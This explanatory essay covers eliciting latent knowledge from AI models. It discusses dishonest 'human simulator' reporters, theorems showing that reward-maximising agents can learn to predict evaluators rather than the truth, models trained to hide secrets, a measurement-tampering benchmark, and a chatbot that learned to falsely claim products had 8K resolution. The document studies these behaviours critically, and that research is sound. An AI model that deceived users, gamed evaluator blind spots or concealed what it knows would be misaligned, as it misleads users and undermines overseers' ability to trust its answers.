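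Labels from better-informed people help up to a point. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and a human operator secretly exploits flaw 9. An observer who considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will think nothing happened. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 flaws gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could extend what people understand, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor.

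### A reward for varied answers

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the predictor's internal state. If two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers.

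A dishonest reporter can satisfy this by guessing. Suppose a person who sees a diamond on the video thinks there is a 5% chance that it is a fake. The reporter can treat an arbitrary part of the predictor's state as a die roll and answer "stolen" for 5% of such videos. If 50 of 1,000 videos hide a theft, it will on average catch 2.5 of the thefts and raise 47.5 false alarms. It still fits the training labels, because people were certain about those cases and so it had nothing to guess.

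Another proposal rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, since random answers would be hard to use. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words. Even if engineers prevent this, the reporter may be able to encode the information in its answers about details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable models become. These counterexamples are therefore not predictions, and a method they reject might still work on most real models.

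### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about the problem using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides.

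The facts with arrows into a decision are observable for the agent when it makes that decision, and all others are latent. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine is latent because the report doesn't mention it, but sunshine affects the temperature, so the AI may be able to infer it. The developers see only the same report, so the reward they give can't depend directly on sunshine, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

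A fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the fact is latent for whoever asks the question. The model may observe the fact, or may only be better than the asker at inferring it. For instance, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone's software can work out the shapes of objects from them.

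An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable given what it observes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees who must rule on offside. The first trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes. The second wrongly believes that his linesmen took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both rulings are honest but not truthful, the first because the referee lacked information and the second because he misread the information he had.

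Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers where they can check them. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding true answers is equivalent to rewarding honesty. These require the agent to be able to guess correctly: whatever it observes, one answer must be the most likely and almost always right. Friedl and colleagues prove that this requirement holds exactly when the observations determine the answer with probability 1, which is the determination test applied to the agent's input.

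The agent must also be capable enough. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that acts almost optimally under every change to its environment must have an almost correct causal model of it, so its probabilities are close to the true ones. If each is within 0.4, for example, the agent gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.6 and every other answer at most 0.4, so its best guess is right. Honest policies are then exactly the truthful ones. The theorem doesn't establish how capable the agent must be in practice. It also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, which would not hold if someone used them to choose plans for the vault.

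### When predicting the evaluator pays better

In the other two theorems, an evaluator rewards the agent for giving the answer she thinks is correct. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives this answer an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An agent that maximises its reward then gives her most likely verdict instead of its own best guess. Every robustly capable agent, one that acts optimally under every distribution considered, is therefore dishonest.

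In their example, a model predicts whether code is correct, and a human engineer provides the labels. If some of the training code has a timing bug that the model can recognise and the engineer misses eight times in ten, answering "correct" matches her label on that code 80% of the time, and the honest answer matches only 20%. If she missed the bug only three times in ten, the honest answer would match 70% of the time and "correct" only 30%. So for yes-or-no questions that the model can settle, her mistakes do little harm unless she is wrong more often than right on a group of cases that the model can recognise.

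Missing information easily produces such groups. An inspector who can't see cracks and knows that most bridges are sound will call every cracked bridge sound, and a model whose inputs show the cracks can predict those verdicts perfectly.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. If the timing bug appears in one snippet in 1,000, learning the engineer's blind spot adds only 0.6 matches per 1,000 labels, so a model might not learn it.

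Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the training labels contain no mistakes. Suppose the engineer labels only simple code and gets every label right. Users later submit code with a flaw too subtle for her to notice. A model that judges correctness will call this code incorrect, while an evaluation simulator, which predicts her verdict, will call it correct. Both models had perfect scores in training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

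The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The two goals favour the same policies throughout training but different ones on some later distribution. An agent that fully pursues the second goal therefore passes every test in training but fails on that later distribution.

In the earlier accounting, target error is zero on the training cases because the engineer labeled them correctly. That accounting averaged over a single population of cases, so it doesn't show what the model will do with code from a different population.

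### How far the impossibility reaches

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may produce either. If a strategy is indifferent between agents with perfect scores, and the evaluation simulator is one of them, it follows immediately that training may produce the simulator. The useful part of the proof is showing that the simulator gets a perfect score. The theorem does not cover strategies that favour honest agents over equally capable dishonest ones.

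The argument also shows only that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Its lemma covers any two goals that agree in training and diverge later. It applies equally to a model that judges code honestly except in programming languages absent from training, and few people would expect a model to learn that exception. The evaluation simulator is a more serious worry because predicting the evaluator is, in a sense, the rule that generated the labels, and any evaluator mistake that the model can learn makes training favour the simulator. However, the predictor has already worked out what is happening to the diamond, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way to answer is to translate that into human language.

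Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch in variables may be a large part of the problem. A map of the room is easy to turn into an answer about the diamond, but a model might predict videos well using concepts that have no simple human counterpart, and it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. The assumption of shared variables seems to matter more for Theorem 4.1, which offers some hope, than for Theorem 5.2, because dropping it would hardly make honesty easier to train.

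Developers might break the tie with an inductive bias, a tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity. This could favor a translator, which needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, over a human simulator, which must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the human model stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favoring the simulator.

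They are more hopeful about penalising computation. A translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to repeat the human's reasoning from the video. If the training questions required enough reasoning, answering them honestly might take the least computation. They couldn't rule this out and left it for further research.

Developers could also look inside the model, since Theorem 5.2 concerns strategies that depend only on its behaviour. This doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity, because researchers usually need examples with known answers to find where a network represents the truth, and a representation of what a person would conclude may fit those examples too. Experiments would have to show which representation they find.

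### Reading answers from a network's activations

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers on cue. They built 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, when asked in a prompt containing Bob whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, a model answered according to whether the city is east of Greenwich.

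The researchers then trained probes, which are linear formulas that calculate a score from the numbers inside one layer of the network (the activations). In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the researchers didn't restrict its training to easy questions.

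Most of the shortfall came from a lack of suitable labels. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the difference, so the network still represented the truth while giving wrong answers.

The best method recovered 92% of the difference on the hemisphere questions but only 40% on a set of science questions. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the best method's recovery only from 87% to 83%, but it lowered the recovery of a method that finds its formula largely without labels from 67% to about zero.

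They also tried a detector that only flags unusual activations. They trained it on Alice's easy questions as examples of normal activations, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of up to 0.95. A detector like this can flag an answer that an evaluator shouldn't trust, but it doesn't identify the right one.

This is encouraging, but the test leaves out the central difficulty of the diamond problem, which is distinguishing the truth from the conclusions of a person who is right about every easy question. Bob gets easy questions wrong as well as hard ones, so a probe that had learned Bob's rule would have fitted the training labels badly. The probes only had to distinguish the truth from what the model was about to say.

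*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds that difficulty into four datasets. One consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's contents for hardness, shine and the word "Diamond". In a trusted set of 5,000 simple programs, the measurements always agree with the truth. In some of another 20,000 programs, all three are positive although the diamond is gone. For instance, the robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the word.

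In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements are positive" are either both true or both false for every program. A classifier that learns the second rule fits that set perfectly but misses every successful case of tampering. Outside the trusted set, one in five programs with three positive measurements is a fake.

A model trained on the true answers could easily detect the diamond, so the models were capable of detecting it. Without those answers, the researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers created the tampering by hand instead of training an AI to tamper, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real models would tamper. Both studies used models far weaker than current ones.

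### Models that keep a secret

Researchers have recently tested ways to make a model reveal a fact that it uses but won't state. As a proof of concept, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They recovered the word both with and without access to the model's internals.

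Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model for a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The first hinted at a secret word. The second followed a coded instruction but refused to decode it. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret.

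The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, which required no access to the model's internals. When the researchers questioned the models directly, this kind of technique let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender. It worked much less well with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

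Reading the model's internals usually helped the auditor too, but less. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active at that moment. They also found that such results are easy to inflate. In an earlier draft, they trained two of the models without any unrelated conversations, which left unusually strong traces of the secret in the activations and made the methods that read internals look unrealistically good on the secret word.

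The auditor's task was easier because it knew what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, there were only two options, so a blind guess would be right half the time. The secrets also came from a single round of fine-tuning, and secrets that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find.

More importantly, a person could recognise and check these facts. The experiments test whether an auditor can get past a refusal, but not whether a fluent answer about something nobody can check is the model's own best guess or a prediction of what people would accept.

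Other researchers train a second network to interpret activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes *LatentQA* and *Activation Oracles* as examples of this approach. It instead trains an additional persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states. If people train these systems on questions they can answer, the same ambiguity may remain for questions they can't.

### What an honest model can't tell anyone

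If all of this worked and the bridge model answered every question honestly, the inspector could ask about the strain log and score bridges as though she had seen it. This would halve the error of a model trained on her scores.

If she asks about the internal joint, which nobody has measured, the model can only guess. If sound and cracked joints are equally common and unrelated to anything in the model's input, an honest answer is right half the time. If the joint and the log agree on three bridges in four, as in the earlier variation, the model can use the log to infer the joint's likely state and be right 75% of the time. Elicitation can recover what a model observes or can infer, but it can't add information to the model's input.

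A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, just as a good decision based on limited information doesn't show that the goal was wrong. An honest model asked which of the clinic's patients are allergic answers no for each, because that is the more probable answer, and is wrong about the 30% who are allergic.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty by a single best guess, so a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same honest answer. A doctor would learn more from "there is a 30% chance of an allergy". Developers can use scoring rules to train a model to report such probabilities, because these rules reward a forecaster most, on average, for stating its real probabilities. But calculating the reward requires the true outcome. The clinic can test some patients for the allergy, but nobody can score a forecast about a theft that no one can detect.

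## Choosing a remedy and testing that it worked

The right remedy depends on whether only the model lacks a fact or the reviewer who labeled its training data lacked it too. If a model reports a 30% chance of an allergy, the clinic can prescribe anyway, refer the patient to a doctor or order a blood test. But a model trained on labels from a reviewer who couldn't see allergies will never report that 30%, so the clinic has to fix the labels first.

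### When only the model lacks the fact

The most direct remedy is to add the missing fact to the model's input. Someone then has to collect it for every future case as well as for the training data. A record of past patients' allergies doesn't help if the form for new patients has no question about allergies. The labels already reflect the fact, so the error on the labels and the error on the goal should fall together. At the clinic, both should fall from 30% to zero.

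It may be cheaper to collect the fact only when it is worth having. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d, the price of passing the case to someone else. If the best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the model should abstain when

p < 1 − d.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to Chow's work of 1970. At the clinic, p is 0.7. If d is 0.2, prescribing drug A has an expected loss of 0.3 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2. A blood test that identifies the right drug is better than both if it adds a loss of less than 0.2, so a test that adds 0.1 is worth doing.

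An imperfect test helps less. Suppose it gives the right result for 90% of allergic patients and 90% of the others. After a negative result, the chance of an allergy is about 4.5%, so the model should prescribe drug A. After a positive result, the chance is about 79%, so the model should abstain, because drug B would be wrong 21% of the time and abstaining has a slightly lower expected loss. The average loss after the test is 0.098. Adding the 0.1 charged for the test brings the total to 0.198, barely less than the loss from abstaining without a test. A test that is right only 60% of the time doesn't help here, because the model should abstain whatever the result.

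The same calculation applies to asking the user a question, which takes the user's time and may produce a wrong answer. The measure to track is the total burden, including tests, questions and referrals. Accuracy on the answered cases alone is a poor guide, because a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

Abstaining doesn't supply the missing fact. Since the clinic's records are all identical, the rule refers every patient, which helps only if the doctor who takes over can find out about the allergy or would do less harm than the model without knowing. But abstaining does prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable at any model size, but that models can still abstain when uncertain.

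### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right gains 0.01 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this grading. They prove that abstaining is never optimal under it, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that can search still scores higher on average by guessing when the search finds nothing, and asking for clarification earns no credit.

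They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A mistake costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2. This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − d, so the clinic's abstention cost of 0.2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4.

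Earlier tests that penalised mistakes mostly did not state the penalty in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating a confidence threshold lets one model do best at every threshold, while leaving it unstated forces developers to guess how much caution the test rewards. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the well-known ones reward guessing.

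### What happened when evaluations stated the threshold

Several evaluations in 2026 used this approach or something similar. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument. According to Moon's summary, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

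Moon tested whether models that abstain more are actually following the threshold. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. These models responded to the wording of the instructions and hardly at all to the threshold, so an engineer who looked only at the 91% would have wrongly concluded that the models had become more cautious.

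Wording mattered for a larger model too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt written for GPT-4o and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, it abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for mistakes without telling models the best threshold. Moon reports that the models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the results.

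This suggests applying the threshold outside the model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer questions and used a filter to release only the answers whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded the threshold. In the baseline, the estimate came from the same model's judgement of its answer, adjusted on 500 questions with known answers. They compared this with a separate scorer trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the trained scorer raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the answering model itself by reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain.

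On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the trained scorer beat the baseline but did worse than always abstaining. Moon had a similar result with a filter calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to another dataset, PopQA, at a threshold of 0.75. Engineers therefore need to calibrate a filter on the kind of cases it will be used on, and to compare its score with the score for always abstaining.

Moon and Terven and colleagues used questions with known answers, so the errors come mostly from what the models failed to learn. Abstaining is also the right response when the input doesn't determine the answer, but these results don't show how well a model would recognise such inputs.

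### Rewarding exploration that no demonstration shows

A learner that copies a better-informed teacher never learns to look for the information it lacks, because the teacher never needs to look for it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger behind it gives −100. Listening gives −1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The teacher knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. A learner that copies the teacher picks a door at random and gets −45 on average, while one that listens first gets 9 (ignoring a small discount for delay).

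Their method doesn't copy the teacher's actions. It has three phases:

1. Infer which rewards would make the teacher's actions sensible, given what the teacher knew in each demonstration. If the best road is usually closed, for example, the teacher will usually take a detour. A learner that ignored the closure might conclude that the teacher likes the detour.
2. Add a prior, or starting belief, about the reward for exploratory actions such as listening, since no demonstration contains them. The prior sets this reward at k times the highest possible reward, where k is uncertain and can be negative.
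3. In a simulator, train a policy to earn the most reward on average over everything it is unsure about, including the tiger's position. The policy updates its beliefs as it acts, so it will listen when the information is worth the cost.

In experiments on the two-door problem, learners with a higher average k listened more often and found the gold more often. Vuorio and colleagues also tested the learner in a maze, which it saw in images from above. With a suitable prior, the learner behaved much like one trained on hand-written rewards. Without the prior, it started by choosing a door at random.

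Unlike ADVISOR, which mixes imitation and reinforcement learning, the method needs no reward signal during training. But engineers must supply a simulator and specify which exploratory actions are allowed. In the experiments, the learner also had the exact formula for updating its beliefs, which would rarely be available in practice. A bad prior makes the learner explore too much or too little.

Engineers should check whether such a remedy worked by measuring the reward that the learner earns on new tasks. A successful remedy should lower the learner's agreement with the teacher, because the learner will now listen, which the teacher never does.

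### When only the evaluator lacks the fact

In the bridge example, showing the inspector the strain log halves the model's error, as the earlier table showed. Reading the log takes her time, and she may need some training to do it. Engineers can test this with little effort before they retrain anything, by asking her to grade a few dozen bridges again with the log. If her labels stay the same, retraining on them won't help. If she can't have the log, engineers can try to model her beliefs or read the answer from the model's internals, though both approaches have the difficulties described earlier.

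Users can sometimes check a chatbot's claim only later. A shopper who asks whether a television has 8K resolution may not be able to check before buying, but will find out afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback from before and after users find out. Their chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user could not. They scored each conversation's true value as 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

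In one experiment, researchers trained chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons for each type of shop or service, with a larger language model playing the user. When the simulated user judged each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training but the true value to the user fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. When the larger model instead simulated the purchase and its outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together. A false claim can raise a shopper's expectations but doesn't improve the product, so the chatbot gains less from making it when feedback comes after the outcome.

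Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to switch to the better chatbot.

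A simulation can only reveal facts the simulator has, so it wouldn't expose a crack that nobody has measured. Outcomes also reveal little about the options people rejected. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so this feedback could miss a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases. Real outcomes avoid the simulator's mistakes but may take years to arrive, and some are too harmful to wait for.

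### Paying for a few better labels

If correct labels are expensive, engineers can get them for a few cases and use ordinary labels for the rest. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide the budget. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on weak labels from a model with half a billion, then on correct labels. In the main comparison, a correct label cost a fictitious dollar and a weak one ten cents, though only the ratio matters. The table gives the best average accuracy over three sets of questions.

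| Budget in dollars | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, because the few correct labels it could buy were too few to teach the model the task. A mixture worked best with a medium budget, and only correct labels with a large one. At 257 dollars, nine in ten labels were weak, so about half the money went on each kind. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, reached 92% on one benchmark after training on ten examples.

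These budgets may not apply when the evaluator lacks a fact. The weak labels came from a small model with limited skill, and a stronger model can often correct for that kind of mistake. An inspector who never sees the strain log makes the same omission every time, so training on more of her labels will only reinforce it.

Her labels can still save money if a model learns from them how visible condition affects safety, and engineers use n load tests only to estimate how much the strain log adds. The unmeasured joint acts as noise in that estimate, so the expected error is 1 + 1/n, or 1.05 with 20 tests, compared with 2 before. If engineers used the same 20 tests to estimate the effects of both the log and the visible condition, the error would be about 1.1.

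Twenty tests are enough here because the engineers already suspect that the log matters. If any of a thousand readings might matter, they would need far more tests. They should measure success on fresh load tests. The model's error on the inspector's labels should rise from 0 to about 1, since it now uses a fact that she ignores.

### When nobody has the fact

If the records contain no information about whether a joint is cracked, no training method can enable the model to determine it. The city has to buy an ultrasound scanner and use the results in both the model's inputs and the labels. Until then, the city can choose actions that are acceptable whether or not the joint is cracked.

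In the earlier example, an open bridge is worth 5 if sound and −15 if cracked. Suppose a weight limit makes it worth 2 if sound and −1 if cracked. If 80% of joints are sound, the limit is better even on average, at 1.4 compared with 1. If 95% are sound, opening without a limit is worth 4 on average and the limit only 1.85, so the city gives up an average of 2.15 per bridge to avoid ever losing more than 1 on any bridge. The two options are equal on average when about 82% of joints are sound, so a city that can't tell whether the share is 75% or 90% has a good reason to choose the limit.

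This also shows how much a scan is worth. If 95% of joints are sound and the scan is perfect, the city could open the sound bridges and close the cracked ones, for an average of 4.75. That is a gain of 0.75 for a city that would otherwise open every bridge and 2.9 for one that would limit them all, so the second city should be willing to pay more for the scanner.

Caution can also prevent a system from doing its job. In Vuorio and colleagues' two-door experiment, a learner whose prior valued listening as highly as the gold never stopped listening. A cautious policy should reduce the worst loss, and engineers should report how much it lowers the average value. Caution does not change the missing-information error, because the model still can't distinguish sound joints from cracked ones.

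### Better scores with the same errors

A richer input, more labels and a larger model can all improve the training score without helping patients. These are often the most tempting remedies because engineers can usually add them without changing the evaluation.

Suppose the clinic's 200 reviewers can't see allergies and mark drug A as right for everyone. Half of the reviewers choose tablets and half choose syrup, which makes no difference to patients. A model that doesn't receive the reviewer's name can match only half the labels. Adding the name lets it learn each reviewer's habit. More labels help it learn the habits of reviewers who had few examples, and a larger network can store all 200 habits. These changes raise agreement with the labels from 50% towards 100%, but 30% of patients still get a drug they are allergic to. Testing on new labels won't reveal these errors, because the labels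 come from the same reviewers.

A model that takes actions can also improve its score without improving the intended result. In the maintenance example, if a small model paints half the bridges and a larger one paints them all, the average score rises from 0.5 to 1, but the bridges are no safer.

The opposite mistake is to abandon a good remedy because it doesn't work alone. An engineer who gave the crack scan to only the model, then to only the inspector, would see no benefit and reject both changes. When neither the model nor the inspector has the information, she needs to test giving it to both.

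She should also run the old and new models on the same audited cases. Suppose she wants to confirm that the notes about adrenaline pens lowered the clinic's error from 30% to 15%. If both models handle the same 200 audited patients, the margin of error on that improvement is about ±5 percentage points, compared with about ±8 if each model handles a separate sample of 200.

### From diagnosis to check

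The table assumes that the engineer has found out who lacks the fact and has set aside a random audit sample with full information.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What should change | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input and labels contain the fact, but the model hasn't learned to use it | More data or a better model | Error on the labels and audit error both fall | Only the error on the labels falls |
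| Only the model lacks the fact, and it is cheap to collect | Add it to the input | Error on the labels and audit error both fall | Neither falls, even with plenty of data |
| Only the model lacks the fact, and each look is expensive | Let the model look, ask or abstain | Total cost falls, including looks and referrals | The model does worse than always abstaining, or ignores the threshold |
| The demonstrator knows more than the learner | Make exploration worthwhile in training | Reward on new tasks rises | The learner never explores, or never stops |
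| Only the evaluator lacks the fact, and someone can show it to her | Show it to her and collect new labels | Her labels change, then audit error falls | Her labels stay the same |
| Only the evaluator lacks the fact, and it comes out later | Collect feedback after the outcome | True value and later ratings rise | Only immediate ratings rise |
| Only the evaluator lacks the fact, and it is expensive to establish | Add a few labels made with full information | Error on fresh audited cases falls, even if error on the old labels rises | The model still matches the old labels where they are wrong |
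| Nobody has the fact, but someone could measure it | Measure it and give it to both the model and the evaluator | Audit error falls once both have it | Audit error stays the same with both changes in place |
| Nobody can measure the fact yet | Choose actions that are acceptable either way | The worst loss shrinks | The average value given up exceeds what the protection is worth |
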